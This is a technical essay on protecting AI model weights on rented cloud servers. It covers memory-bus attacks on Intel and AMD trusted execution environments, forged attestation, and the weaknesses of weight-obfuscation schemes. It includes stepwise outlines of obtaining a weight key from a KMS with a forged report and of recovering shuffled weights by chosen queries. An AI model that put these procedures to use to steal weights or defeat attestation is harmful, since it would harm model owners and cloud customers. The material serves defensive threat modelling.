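Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing it, and controlling the data. Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on memory attacks, lists snooping on the memory bus among the threats that confidential computing promises to stop.

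A cloud provider owns its machines and can open them, but Intel's and AMD's threat models both exclude an attacker who does. When two teams reported interposer attacks on SGX, Intel replied that it didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, because it had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the same position on a third attack, TEE.fail. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announced that the company would provide no mitigations, as did its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) four weeks later. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies gave the same answer to DDRop in September 2026.

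The researchers reply that excluding physical attacks removes much of the protection customers think they are buying. De Meulemeester and colleagues, who built DDRop, point out that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that chip makers design server TEEs for data centres and leave physical security to the operator, while many services use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting an operator. Some blockchains let any machine with a valid attestation join, wherever it is. Moore, a security specialist with more than thirty years of experience, said in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) that he was surprised to see Intel and AMD rule out physical access "when it's the entire point".

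The chip makers have a fair defence, since they published the exclusion before the attacks, but it often doesn't reach customers. The same article counted more than a dozen organisations whose assurances about TEEs were confusing, misleading or false. Even Nvidia's documents are inconsistent with those of its partners. Nertney and Mandakolathur count interposers on main memory as in scope for Nvidia's confidential GPUs, but these GPUs work only with processors from Intel or AMD, and both companies exclude such interposers.

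The claim that the cloud provider can't read the weights therefore holds, at most, for employees who can't physically open the server. The company has to decide whether that protection is enough.

### Equal data gives equal ciphertext

Intel and AMD use deterministic memory encryption. If K is the key, a the address and p the data, the processor stores the ciphertext

c = E(K, a, p)

Nothing in this formula changes from one write to the next, which causes the repeated ciphertext described in the previous section.

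Suppose a program writes a secret bit to the same address five times, and an attacker with an interposer sees the ciphertexts 9C, 41, 41, 9C, 9C (real ones are 16 bytes long). Even without the key, the attacker can tell that the second and third values were equal and that the other three were equal to each other. If the attacker also knows that the first value was 0, the sequence must be 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. According to Intel, WireTap builds a dictionary that translates ciphertexts in this way for data that can take only a few values.

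Such a dictionary doesn't work for the weights. A 16-byte block holds eight weights, which together could take up to 2¹²⁸ values, and the loader writes each block only once. The same eight weights would also produce completely different ciphertext at another address. An attacker who only observes the bus therefore learns almost nothing directly about the 140 GB of weights.

Signing keys are more exposed, because signing code often works through a secret number a few bits at a time. With four bits per step, each step has only 16 possible values, and an attacker who recognises their ciphertexts can read off the number piece by piece. Intel's attestation uses a common signature method called ECDSA. A signature on a message with hash h contains two numbers, r and s, where

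s = (h + rd)/k

Here d is the private key and k is a secret number that the signer uses only once. (The calculation is done modulo a fixed large number.) Anyone can see r, s and h, so someone who learns k can work out the private key:

d = (sk − h)/r

This explains why Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature to get an Intel attestation key. It also explains why the WireTap researchers, according to SecurityWeek, suggest encrypting the signature inside the attestation report, so that an attacker doesn't have s.

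AMD tried to close this leak on its Zen 5 server processors by stopping the hypervisor from reading a guest's ciphertext, but an interposer doesn't go through the hypervisor. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a guest on such a processor, even though the guest used OpenSSL's constant-time signing code, which runs the same way whatever the key. A company that chooses an AMD server for this feature is therefore protected from an attacker with root access, but not from one who uses an interposer.

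### Old data that still decrypts

The second weakness is the lack of freshness, which lets an attacker change what a program does without decrypting anything. Suppose the company's virtual machine has a flag at address a that allows remote logins. The flag is 1 during setup, and the program sets it to 0 before requesting the weight key. If an attacker drops that write, the memory still holds the old ciphertext E(K, a, 1). When the program reads the flag, the processor correctly decrypts the old ciphertext and returns 1, so remote logins stay on.

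De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone stops you from writing a new line, you will later read the old one and have no way to tell that it is out of date.

As an earlier section explained, an authentication code alone doesn't help. The processor would have to include a version number v that increases with every write:

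c = E(K, a, v, p)

Encrypting the same data again would then produce a different ciphertext, and old ciphertext would no longer match the current version. This would remove both weaknesses, provided that the attacker can't reset v. The original SGX kept such version numbers, but Intel dropped them so that SGX could protect much more memory.

### From $170,000 to $159

Memory-bus attacks are older than these four. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in 2020, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, that an attacker could follow an enclave's memory accesses, because the processor encrypts data but not addresses. Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for an estimated attack cost of around $170,000. At the time, operators of TEE services could argue that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment.

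That argument has become hard to maintain. The 2024 BadRAM attack required one-time physical access to a memory module and cost about $10 (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025, *BadRAM*). It made two addresses refer to the same place in memory, so chip makers added a check for such duplicates when the machine starts. Battering RAM avoids the check by creating the duplicates after startup. KU Leuven, where several of the Battering RAM researchers work, concluded that the software fixes had left the underlying hardware exposed.

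The table lists the four attacks since then. A passive attack only records memory traffic, while an active one changes it. The figures for WireTap and Battering RAM come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment.

| Attack | Memory | Method | Cost | Systems affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Passive | About $1,000 | Intel SGX | Attestation keys extracted |
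| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Active | Under $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Enclave memory read and altered on SGX; attestation falsified on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys extracted; signing keys taken from an AMD guest |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Active | $159 in parts | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Guest memory read and attestation forged on TDX; more limited effects on SEV-SNP |

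The first two attacks work on DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, which a company would expect to find in a recent eight-GPU server, as affected by TEE.fail. DDR5 made active attacks harder for a while. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that its new command format blocks the method Battering RAM used. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers still expected a DDR5 version because nobody had fixed the underlying problem. Less than a year later, DDRop carried out an active attack on DDR5 by a different method.

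The prices in the table understate what an attack costs. De Meulemeester and colleagues calculated the $159 figure for a batch of ten, excluding research and assembly. The attacker also has to control the server's software and get someone into the data centre. Research is the expensive part, but the DDRop team has published its designs and code, so later attackers don't have to repeat that work.

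### How a stolen key makes an ordinary GPU look protected

Intel gives each SGX or TDX machine a certification key, which certifies the attestation key that signs the machine's attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. They could then create their own attestation keys and use any computer to sign any report they liked for TEEs that didn't exist.

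Nvidia's confidential GPUs depend on the processor's attestation report, because only the attested virtual machine ensures that a GPU report comes from the right GPU. If an attacker forges that report, there may be no such virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues took a valid GPU report from a different computer and presented it as their own. Their workloads passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection. They tested this on two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, which used dstack, a tool for running packaged programs in TDX.

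Applied to the company's server, the attack would need no flaw in the eight GPUs:

1. An attacker with root copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key from the provider's storage.
2. The attacker asks the KMS for the data key from an ordinary computer, with a forged processor report that contains the approved loader's measurement and the attacker's own public key.
3. Eight genuine GPU reports, which the attacker has obtained for the KMS's nonce from another server, accompany it.
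4. The KMS finds nothing wrong and encrypts the data key for the attacker.

A dishonest operator could attack the clinic in the same way, by showing it valid reports for a processor and a GPU and then reading its letters on an ordinary machine.

### Why one key endangers other machines

The forged report in this example doesn't have to come from the rented server's processor. A KMS that accepts every up-to-date Intel machine will accept a report signed with a key from any of them. The attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home with no time limit, and use the key against a company on another continent. Guarding the rented server doesn't prevent this attack. The diversion attacks described earlier spread the damage from one compromised machine in a similar way.

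Requiring the latest firmware won't exclude the stolen key either. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the processor's memory encryption, so an affected machine remains "up to date". Intel could revoke a single machine's certificate, but it would first have to learn that someone had extracted the key, which a thief has no reason to reveal.

Damage also spreads when several machines share a secret. Chuang and colleagues, for example, extracted a private key from one machine's enclave on the SECRET network and used it to obtain the network's master key. The network had already lost its master secret to researchers in 2022. Chuang and colleagues didn't use an attestation key, so better protection for Intel's signing enclaves wouldn't have stopped them. If the company rents ten servers for its model, all ten hold the same weights, so the weights are only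 as safe as the least guarded server.

On BuilderNet, an Ethereum service that handles millions of dollars a month, the operator of a machine is the obvious attacker because they have it at home and already have physical access to the hardware. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets from the machine and profit by trading ahead of the service's users.

### What Intel's two integrity modes leave open

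Intel TDX can protect memory in two modes. Logical integrity, the default, marks protected blocks of memory much as Scalable SGX does. Cryptographic integrity, which is optional, uses an authentication code for each block. Intel offers it on 5th generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, and recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM.

DDRop gets around some of this protection by attacking page tables. In TDX, trusted firmware manages these tables and clears each new one before use. If DDRop makes the clearing fail, the table keeps old contents that the attacker has chosen. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach memory that doesn't belong to it. What it can do there depends on the mode:

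| Attack on TDX | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Altering another virtual machine's memory | Possible | Prevented |
| Reading another virtual machine's memory | Possible | Not demonstrated |
| Switching a victim into debug mode | Possible | Prevented |
| Forging the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Possible | Possible |

When the attacker overwrites the victim's settings, the victim's encryption key turns the new data into random noise. In the default mode, the processor accepts this noise, and half the time the noise switches debug mode on. The host can then copy the victim's memory unencrypted and restore the original settings without changing the victim's attestation status. In cryptographic mode, the processor would reject the noise because the authentication code wouldn't match.

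The authentication code doesn't help when attackers alter their own virtual machine, because both the data and its authentication code then use the right key. Attackers can start a virtual machine with any program they like and replace its measurement with that of the company's loader. The processor then signs that measurement with its genuine key, so the attackers don't have to steal anything from the processor.

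Cryptographic integrity would therefore protect the company's running virtual machine from DDRop, but it wouldn't stop an impostor on the same server from asking the KMS for the key. The impostor needs only the 32-byte data key, since the encrypted weights are already on the host. The company should still ask its provider to turn on cryptographic integrity, because in the default mode an attacker could read the loader's memory directly and take the keys for the traffic to the GPUs.

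### Remedies and what they assume

When a processor has no fix for a physical attack, chip makers advise customers to rely on physical security. In response to WireTap, Intel recommended running servers in secure premises and choosing cloud providers with independent physical security, according to The Hacker News (2025). This advice assumes that the attacker doesn't control the guards and that nobody tampered with the server before it arrived. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that someone could plant an interposer during delivery, or swap in modified memory modules. Physical security at one site also doesn't help if someone extracts a key elsewhere.

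Accepting only registered machines deals with that second problem. Chuang and colleagues report that, after their disclosure, TEE services started to check whether a machine is in a secure cloud, and that some are adopting a stricter check against a list of specific processors known to be in safe places, as suggested earlier for AMD's chips. Intel now also states that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the machines' certificates during attestation. A key from a server in the attacker's house would then be useless, because the server's certificate wouldn't be on the list.

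Registration works only if the list is right and every machine on it stays guarded. It doesn't stop someone from attacking a registered machine. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that Meta said its protections for WhatsApp would keep TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers. Meta didn't dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD hardware. With DDRop, an attacker with access to a registered Intel server could run the impostor on it, and the KMS would identify the processor as registered.

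Tamper detection means noticing an attack while it happens. WireTap suggested requiring a higher memory speed, and the equipment for TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which made the attack easier to notice. DDRop runs at full DDR5 speed, so a speed check wouldn't find it. A sensor on the server's case might, but its warning would normally go through the provider's management system, and an attacker who controls that system can suppress it. Tamper detection therefore depends on a separate connection to the company and a response before the attacker has copied the weights.

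The company can get some warning without a sensor. Fitting an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module, normally requires switching the server off first. The company restarts its server once a week, so the KMS should refuse a request for the key on any other day until somebody has inspected the machine. This check would miss a patient attacker who waits for planned maintenance, and it would miss an interposer that arrived with the server, because that would cause no extra restart.

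Memory with both integrity and freshness would remove the need to detect interposers that replay data or drop writes. This protection depends on the attacker being unable to get inside the processor, which a laboratory with an electron microscope might be able to do. The version numbers that provide freshness also don't hide memory addresses, so the attack by Lee and colleagues would still work, though it threatens the clinic's letters more than the model's weights.

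The company can't buy such memory for its server today. De Meulemeester and Wilke note that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned the strong cryptography it requires. The alternative they describe is to build memory and processor into one package, as Nvidia does with the H100's memory, which leaves no exposed wires to tap. They call this inflexible and limited in size. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists protected connections to devices, quantum-resistant cryptography and better attestation as planned additions to TDX, but none of these would restore freshness.

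In the meantime, programs can weaken passive attacks by changing their ciphertext with every write, as described in the previous section. This wouldn't affect DDRop, which doesn't depend on recognising ciphertext.

### Honest, infiltrated and compelled providers

If the provider is honest and its data centre is well guarded, the company can reasonably exclude physical attacks on the rented server, but not on servers elsewhere. An intruder could get root over the internet, copy the encrypted file and forge a report with a key extracted from a machine at home. Registering the server's processor with the KMS takes almost no effort and stops that attack, so long as the provider has named the right processor.

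An infiltrated provider is honest as a firm but employs someone who works for the attacker. DDRop takes minutes to install and afterwards works entirely through software, so the attacker needs a technician who can open the server once and an administrator who controls the host. These may be two people. Suppose they want $200,000 each and the engineering costs another $100,000. The attack then costs $500,000, of which the $159 for parts is about 0.03%. If the weights are worth $10 million to the thief, the attack pays as soon as its chance of success exceeds

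C/V = $500,000/$10,000,000 = 5%

The company should concentrate on the chance that an attack succeeds, because the price of an interposer hardly matters here. It could require two employees from different teams to be present whenever someone opens the server, and have an independent firm inspect the memory modules before the first key release and after every repair. Together with registration, cryptographic integrity and a KMS that refuses unplanned requests, these measures might bring the chance below 5%. That figure would be a guess, because no published study measures how well such a combination works. If relying on it seems too risky, the company shouldn't put these weights on a rented server.

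A legally compelled provider can defeat nearly all of these measures. De Meulemeester and colleagues list a legal order as one way to get the access needed to install DDRop. The provider's own staff would open the server, its guards would let them in, and its inspectors could leave the device out of their report. The server would still contain the registered processor, so a check of the processor's identity would pass. The order might also forbid the provider from telling the company. An outside inspector or an independent sensor would help only if the same government couldn't also compel the inspector or the sensor's operator.

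Against this adversary, the company can run the model on its own hardware in a country whose government it doesn't fear, or accept that the adversary can get the weights. If the company is in the country that issues the order, the authorities can demand the weights from it directly, and a TEE won't protect them. The threat model should therefore state which countries can give orders to the provider, next to its exclusion of physical attacks.

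## What security through obscurity adds, and when it fails

Hiding things from the attacker costs much less than many other measures against a hostile provider. The company could leave its serving program unpublished, scatter the weights around GPU memory in an unusual order, and tell nobody which server holds them. Engineers call this security through obscurity, protection that depends on the attacker not knowing the design, and they usually mean it as a criticism. The criticism can't apply to all secrets, because encryption also depends on the attacker not knowing the decryption key.

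### Three tests for a secret

A secret is more like a key if the company can calculate how hard it is to guess, if the company can replace it after a leak, and if one disclosure doesn't expose every deployment.

The weight key does well on all three. It has 256 random bits, so a billion machines that each tried a billion keys a second would need about 2 × 10⁵¹ years on average. Other things the company might hide do worse:

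| Secret | Can the company calculate its strength? | Can it replace the secret? | Does one leak expose every deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight key | Yes, 2²⁵⁶ possibilities | Yes, by encrypting again, unless someone has copied the old file | No, if each model has its own key |
| Random memory layout | No | Yes, by shuffling again | No, if each server has its own layout |
| Unpublished enclave program | No | Only by writing a new one | Yes |
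| Undisclosed server location | Yes, and it is very low | Only by moving to another server | Yes, if the provider's inventory leaks |

If the provider has two million servers, hiding the location adds about 21 bits of uncertainty, but an intruder on the provider's network can look it up. Keeping the program unpublished fails every test, and the host already has a copy, as explained earlier.

The random layout can be weaker than a key even though it fails only the first test, because a secret with an enormous number of possible values can still be easy to find. The best evidence for this comes from attempts to run secret models on ordinary GPUs.

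### Letting an untrusted GPU do the multiplication

Confidential GPUs keep the host out by themselves, but phones, laptops and many servers don't have them. Researchers have therefore tried combining an ordinary GPU with a TEE on the processor. The TEE disguises some of the numbers, the GPU multiplies them, and the TEE removes the disguise from the result.

Suppose one layer of a network multiplies an input x = (1, 2) by a weight matrix W with the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The correct result is

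xW = (2, 7)

To hide the input, the TEE adds secret noise m = (4, 3) and sends the GPU (5, 5). The GPU multiplies this by W and returns (10, 20). The TEE subtracts the effect of the noise, mW = (8, 13), and gets (2, 7). The GPU never receives x, but it holds W in plain form.

To hide the weights, the TEE can scale the columns of W and change their order. It multiplies the first column by 5 and the second by 2, then swaps them, so the GPU holds a matrix with the rows (2, 10) and (6, 0). Given the plain input (1, 2), the GPU returns (14, 10). The TEE swaps these two numbers back, divides the first by 5 and the second by 2, and again gets (2, 7).

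*Slalom* (2018) introduced this way of dividing the work to hide inputs. It would have helped the clinic keep its letters private, but it left the weights readable.

*Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) hides the weights instead. It multiplies the weights of each operation it sends to the GPU by a secret number, and an SGX enclave later divides the result by that number. By default, about 80% of the suitable operations go to the GPU and the rest stay in the enclave. Shen and colleagues noticed that an attacker could find a secret number by comparing a result entering the enclave, still multiplied by the number, with the same result leaving it after the division. To prevent this, the enclave multiplies its own results by further secret numbers.

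Soter took up to 72.6% less time than running the whole model in SGX, and in its designers' tests it resisted model-stealing attacks about as well. But one secret number per matrix hides very little. If the number is 3, the GPU holds the rows (6, 3) and (0, 9). The ratios between the weights are the same as in W, so an attacker who copies that matrix lacks only the secret number.

### Attacks that start from a public model

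Many companies make their models by fine-tuning a public one, which usually changes the weights only slightly. An attacker can use the public model as a guide to the disguised one. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 2025 paper, *Game of Arrows*, did this to five schemes that scale and reorder columns. Neither operation changes a column's direction. In the example above, the second column of W is (1, 3) and its disguised version is (2, 6), which points the same way. The attacker compares each disguised column with the columns of the public model to find where it belongs.

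*Game of Arrows* also proposed a repair called ArrowCloak. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to every column w of the matrix:

w̃ = pw + qv

The numbers p and q are secret and differ from column to column, so the columns no longer point in their original directions. The designers argued that undoing this was as hard as Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that much modern cryptography relies on. If they had been right, a company could have calculated the scheme's strength, and ArrowCloak would have passed the first test.

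Liu and colleagues showed that the argument is backwards. A proof would have to show that anyone who breaks ArrowCloak could also solve the hard problem, and rewriting ArrowCloak to resemble that problem does not show this. They then broke the scheme. Every column contains some multiple of the same v, so singular value decomposition, a standard technique, can find the shared direction and remove it. In six tests, the attack found the original positions of 99.92 to 100% of the columns without querying the model. The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of inputs.

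Using more secret vectors helps somewhat. When Liu and colleagues raised the number from 64 to 512, agreement fell from 95.53% to 48.05%. But the attack still found 99.98% of the positions, and the extra vectors added to the TEE's work.

A month later, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented a single method that broke ArrowCloak and two other recent schemes, TSQP and LoRO. The paper found that these schemes and several others are combinations of the same four operations: reordering columns, scaling them, changing a few scattered entries, and adding a pattern built from a few vectors. A fully random mask on every entry would be secure, but removing its effect would take the TEE as much computation as the original multiplication.

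Their attack also exploits the way many systems regularly change their masks, as they would change a key. Each new mask gives the attacker another disguised copy of the same weights, and the attack aligns and combines these copies. Properly encrypted copies of a file don't help an attacker in this way.

Zhou and colleagues designed two further operations that mix the columns and rows more thoroughly. With these added, the attacker's copy was on average no more accurate than one made by querying the model from outside. They tested this defence only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to it, and explicitly don't claim that it is secure in general.

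The company in the example trained its own model, so an attacker has no public version to compare it with. That rules out the attacks above but not the next one.

### Reusing the noise

When the TEE hides an input with noise m, it has to know mW to clean up the result. Calculating mW takes as much work as calculating xW, which is the multiplication the TEE wanted to avoid. A tempting shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors in advance, store the product of each with W, and mix them in new proportions every time. With K stored vectors n₁ to n_K and random numbers α₁ to α_K, the TEE uses

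m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K

and gets mW by mixing the stored products in the same proportions.

In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) measured how much time stored noise saves. For one large matrix in each layer of LLaMA-3 8B, calculating new noise on an SGX server took 70 milliseconds, while mixing ten stored vectors took 0.23 milliseconds. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer arrived after 187 seconds with new noise and 3.61 seconds with stored noise. Calculating new noise takes longer for larger matrices. By the same scaling, a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers would need about 22 seconds per token for this step alone.

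The shortcut makes the noise predictable. Suppose the TEE in the small example always uses some multiple of (4, 3). An attacker who gets it to mask the input (0, 0) might receive (8, 6), which reveals the direction of the noise. From then on, the attacker can calculate 3x₁ − 4x₂ from any masked input, because the noise cancels out whatever the value of α:

3(x₁ + 4α) − 4(x₂ + 3α) = 3x₁ − 4x₂

This gives −5 for both the masked input (5, 5) and the true input (1, 2). One stored vector therefore hides only one of the two dimensions. In LLaMA-3 8B the input has 14,336 dimensions, so ten stored vectors hide only ten of them.

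Saini and colleagues used this to steal weights from a system modelled on TransLinkGuard (TLG), an earlier design that protects a model by shuffling its weight matrices. The GPU can use a shuffled matrix only if the TEE shuffles the input in the same way. The TEE adds noise to the input before shuffling it, so that an attacker who controls the GPU can't work out the shuffle by comparing the numbers before and after.

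The attacker in their study knows the model's architecture and every detail of the protocol, and controls the host and the GPU, but doesn't know the shuffles or the noise. The TEE itself has no flaws. Since the TEE's input comes from the GPU, the attacker can send it anything:

1. The attacker sends an input of zeros slightly more than K times and receives pure noise. These samples reveal every direction the noise can take.
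2. The attacker builds a filter that removes those directions from any later output.
3. The attacker sends an input with a single 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, filters the output, and sees where the 1 has moved. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole shuffle.

The attack failed completely with fewer than K noise samples and succeeded every time with K. The table gives the time for one layer's secret shuffle on a single processor thread with K = 10.

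| Model | Queries | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At the rate for LLaMA-3 70B, an attacker would need about 34 hours to steal all 80 layers of the company's model. The stolen copy of LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original. It also ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18, because it no longer needed the TEE.

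The number of possible shuffles greatly overstates the system's strength. The number of ways to order 14,336 items has more than 53,000 digits, while 2²⁵⁶ has 78. But each query revealed part of the shuffle, so the attacker needed only 14,346 of them, whereas a good cipher doesn't let an attacker check a key piece by piece.

Storing more noise vectors, or using a random selection of them each time, made the attack slower but didn't stop it. If the TEE refused inputs of zeros, an attacker could send the same ordinary input repeatedly and subtract one output from another, which also leaves only noise.

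Saini and colleagues ran the attacks on simulations of the protocols, and they based the stored noise on their own view of how TLG would have to work to be fast enough for large models. Their study therefore shows that such a system must be either very slow or insecure, but it doesn't show that anyone has stolen a model from a product. They also attacked Soter, but defeated only its check for tampering. Soter tests the GPU with mixtures of ten stored questions with known answers. An attacker who recognises the mixtures can answer them correctly and falsify everything else.

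### Amulet's new masks for every inference

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, published a design in December 2025 that avoids reusing the noise on its inputs. It hides the weights from the person who owns the device. That person already knows the inputs, so keeping them private isn't a goal. Before the model runs, the TEE multiplies every weight matrix on both sides by random matrices:

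W̃ = Q₁⁻¹WQ₂

For each inference, it also makes a new matrix P and new noise T, and disguises the input X as P(X − T)Q₁. When the GPU multiplies the disguised input by the disguised weights, Q₁ and Q₁⁻¹ cancel. Correcting for the noise then gives PXWQ₂, which is already in the right form for the next layer. The GPU can therefore run the whole network on disguised numbers, and the TEE needs to act only at the beginning and the end.

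This made inference 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than on an unprotected GPU, but eight to nine times faster than running everything in the TEE. The largest model was GPT-2 XL, which is far smaller than the one in the example. Mao and colleagues also used the GPT-2 models to classify sentences, not to generate text.

Preparing new masks still takes time. For the smallest GPT-2, the TEE needed 0.72 seconds to prepare the masks for a single inference. Mao and colleagues suggest doing this while the device is idle, which suits a phone better than a server that handles requests all day. If every token needed its own set, a 500-token answer would require six minutes of preparation.

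Amulet comes with a proof that the disguised weights of each layer reveal nothing about the originals. The same confidence is harder to justify for the parts of a transformer together, because they share masks. In the attention block, the GPU holds two disguised matrices, N⁻¹W_vS and S⁻¹W_oN. An attacker can multiply them, which cancels S:

(N⁻¹W_vS)(S⁻¹W_oN) = N⁻¹(W_vW_o)N

A disguise of this form doesn't change the eigenvalues of W_vW_o, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches what it multiplies. They aren't enough to rebuild the weights, but an attacker might use them to work out which public model the owner started from. A company considering Amulet should want outside cryptographers to examine the design before it relies on the proof.

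The company's rented GPUs have their own protection, which is a better option than masking the model on an ordinary GPU. The masked model would be slower, and it would be secure only as long as nobody found another shortcut.

### Shuffling the weights in GPU memory

*CloakLM* (June 2026) has a more modest aim, stated as "cost imposition, not secrecy". It leaves the weights unchanged but hides how they are arranged in the GPU's memory.

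CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters them across 2 MB pages of GPU memory, instead of using the usual long stretches. The GPU's page tables keep track of the pages, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills the PCIe bus with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone who tries to copy GPU memory over it.

CloakLM reduced the share of address ranges backed by neighbouring pages from 91.41% to 2.38% for the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then copied a GPU's memory and tried to put the pages back in order, checking each attempt against a known correct answer. They rebuilt models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even a 64 MB model in that time with it. The extra bus traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

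The added delays were small. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, mostly because of the extra traffic, and shuffling the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The researchers measured no slowdown in answering as long as the pages weren't reshuffled too often.

They also tested CloakLM against an attack that reconstructs a model from traffic on the PCIe bus. Shuffling the layers reduced the accuracy of a stolen two-class image classifier from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than guessing. They had no device for tapping the bus, so they recorded the transfers in software and simulated what such a device would capture.

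CloakLM doesn't protect against the attacker in the company's draft, because it trusts the operating system, hypervisor and drivers of the machine that runs the model. It is designed to defend against other machines, other customers' GPUs, and people who tap the hardware. An attacker with root on an ordinary server could read the address tables and put every page back in order, and the paper acknowledges that such an attacker can defeat any defence of this kind.

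In a confidential virtual machine, the host can't read those tables, so CloakLM might be useful as a second layer. If a flaw in the GPU's firewall let the host copy the protected region, the host would get the model's pages scattered out of order. It is unknown how long that would delay an attacker. A 2 MB page holds 128 complete rows of a matrix with 8,192 columns, which is plenty for statistical comparison. If the model was derived from a public one, the attacker might match each page to its counterpart in the public model, much as *Game of Arrows* matched columns. The experiment tried only a search through possible page orders.

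Slowing the copying gives the company time to react. If an attacker copies each GPU's 17.5 GB at the measured rates, the bus traffic extends the theft from 16 seconds to about three minutes, and the company could still cut the connection in the second minute. Once the attacker has a full copy, the company can no longer intervene, so a shuffled layout only postpones the loss. That delay helps if the weights will soon be worth less.

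### Arguments for and against hiding the design

Obscurity helps because an attacker who doesn't know where things are has to search, which takes time and leaves traces. The company could also set a trap by storing a second encrypted file with its own wrapped key, which no legitimate program ever uses. Any request to the KMS for that key would reveal an intruder. The trap is worth having even though it depends entirely on obscurity, since it works only while the attacker doesn't know which file is real.

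Obscurity also raises the cost of an attack. In the previous section, an attack costing $500,000 on weights worth $10 million paid off if its chance of success exceeded 5%. If working out a hidden design costs another $100,000, the threshold rises to 6%. But an attacker only has to work out the design once. If 20 companies use the same product, the extra cost is $5,000 per victim, and the threshold rises only to 5.05%.

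The main weakness of this argument is that nobody can calculate the $100,000 figure. It depends on the attacker's skill and tools, and it can drop to almost nothing overnight if a former employee publishes the design, possibly without the company finding out. With a 256-bit key, the company can at least rule out an attacker guessing it.

A hidden design also gets less outside review. ArrowCloak's designers believed they had a mathematical argument for its security, and outsiders could find the mistake because the designers had published their work. A company that kept a similar scheme secret might have gone on believing it was secure.

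Publication helps attackers too. If ArrowCloak had remained a trade secret, Liu and colleagues wouldn't have broken it, and a thief might never have tried. Whether secrecy is worth it depends mostly on who can get the design anyway. An attacker with root can disassemble the serving program, though this is slower than reading source code. The clinic's security expert probably won't spend months doing so. Withholding the source therefore delays the attacker somewhat, but stops the people most likely to report a bug from reviewing the code.

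Hiding the program also makes attestation less useful to the clinic, as an earlier section explained, but hiding a random choice doesn't. The company could publish the code that shuffles the pages, let everyone check its hash, and keep only the order secret. If an attacker learned the order, the company could shuffle again. The trap is also compatible with attestation, because the decoy file isn't part of the measured program.

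Obscurity is therefore easiest to justify when it adds to a defence that would hold without it, and when the hidden part is random and easy to change. It is hardest to justify when a vendor offers it as a substitute for isolation or encryption, or as a reason to keep the code secret.

### How to record it in a threat model

A threat model should list obscurity as a source of delay and never as a guarantee. If the company used CloakLM in its confidential virtual machine, the entry might read:

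- Hidden: the order of the weights' pages in GPU memory, chosen at random at each start.
- Hidden from: an attacker who can copy GPU memory but can't read the guest's address tables.
- Delay before the attacker has a copy: about three minutes per GPU instead of 16 seconds, if the bus behaves as it did in the 2026 tests.
- Delay afterwards: more than eight hours against a search through page orders, and unknown against better methods.
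- Use of the delay: an alarm on unusual bus traffic, after which the company disconnects the server.
- Ends when: someone takes over the guest, or publishes a faster way to sort the pages.

The delay is useful only if the company can act before it ends. If the alarm takes five minutes to reach an engineer, a three-minute delay protects nothing, and the company should either automate the response or delete the entry.

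To check for hidden dependence on obscurity, a reviewer can cross out all such entries, assume the attacker has read the whole design, and reread the guarantees. The company's claim that root on the host can't read the weights should still hold, because it depends on the TEE, the GPU's firewall and the key. If the company ran masked weights on an ordinary GPU with stored noise, the claim would fail, because the attacker in Saini and colleagues' study needed only to know the design. The company would then have to withdraw the claim, even if its vendor advertised many possible shuffles.
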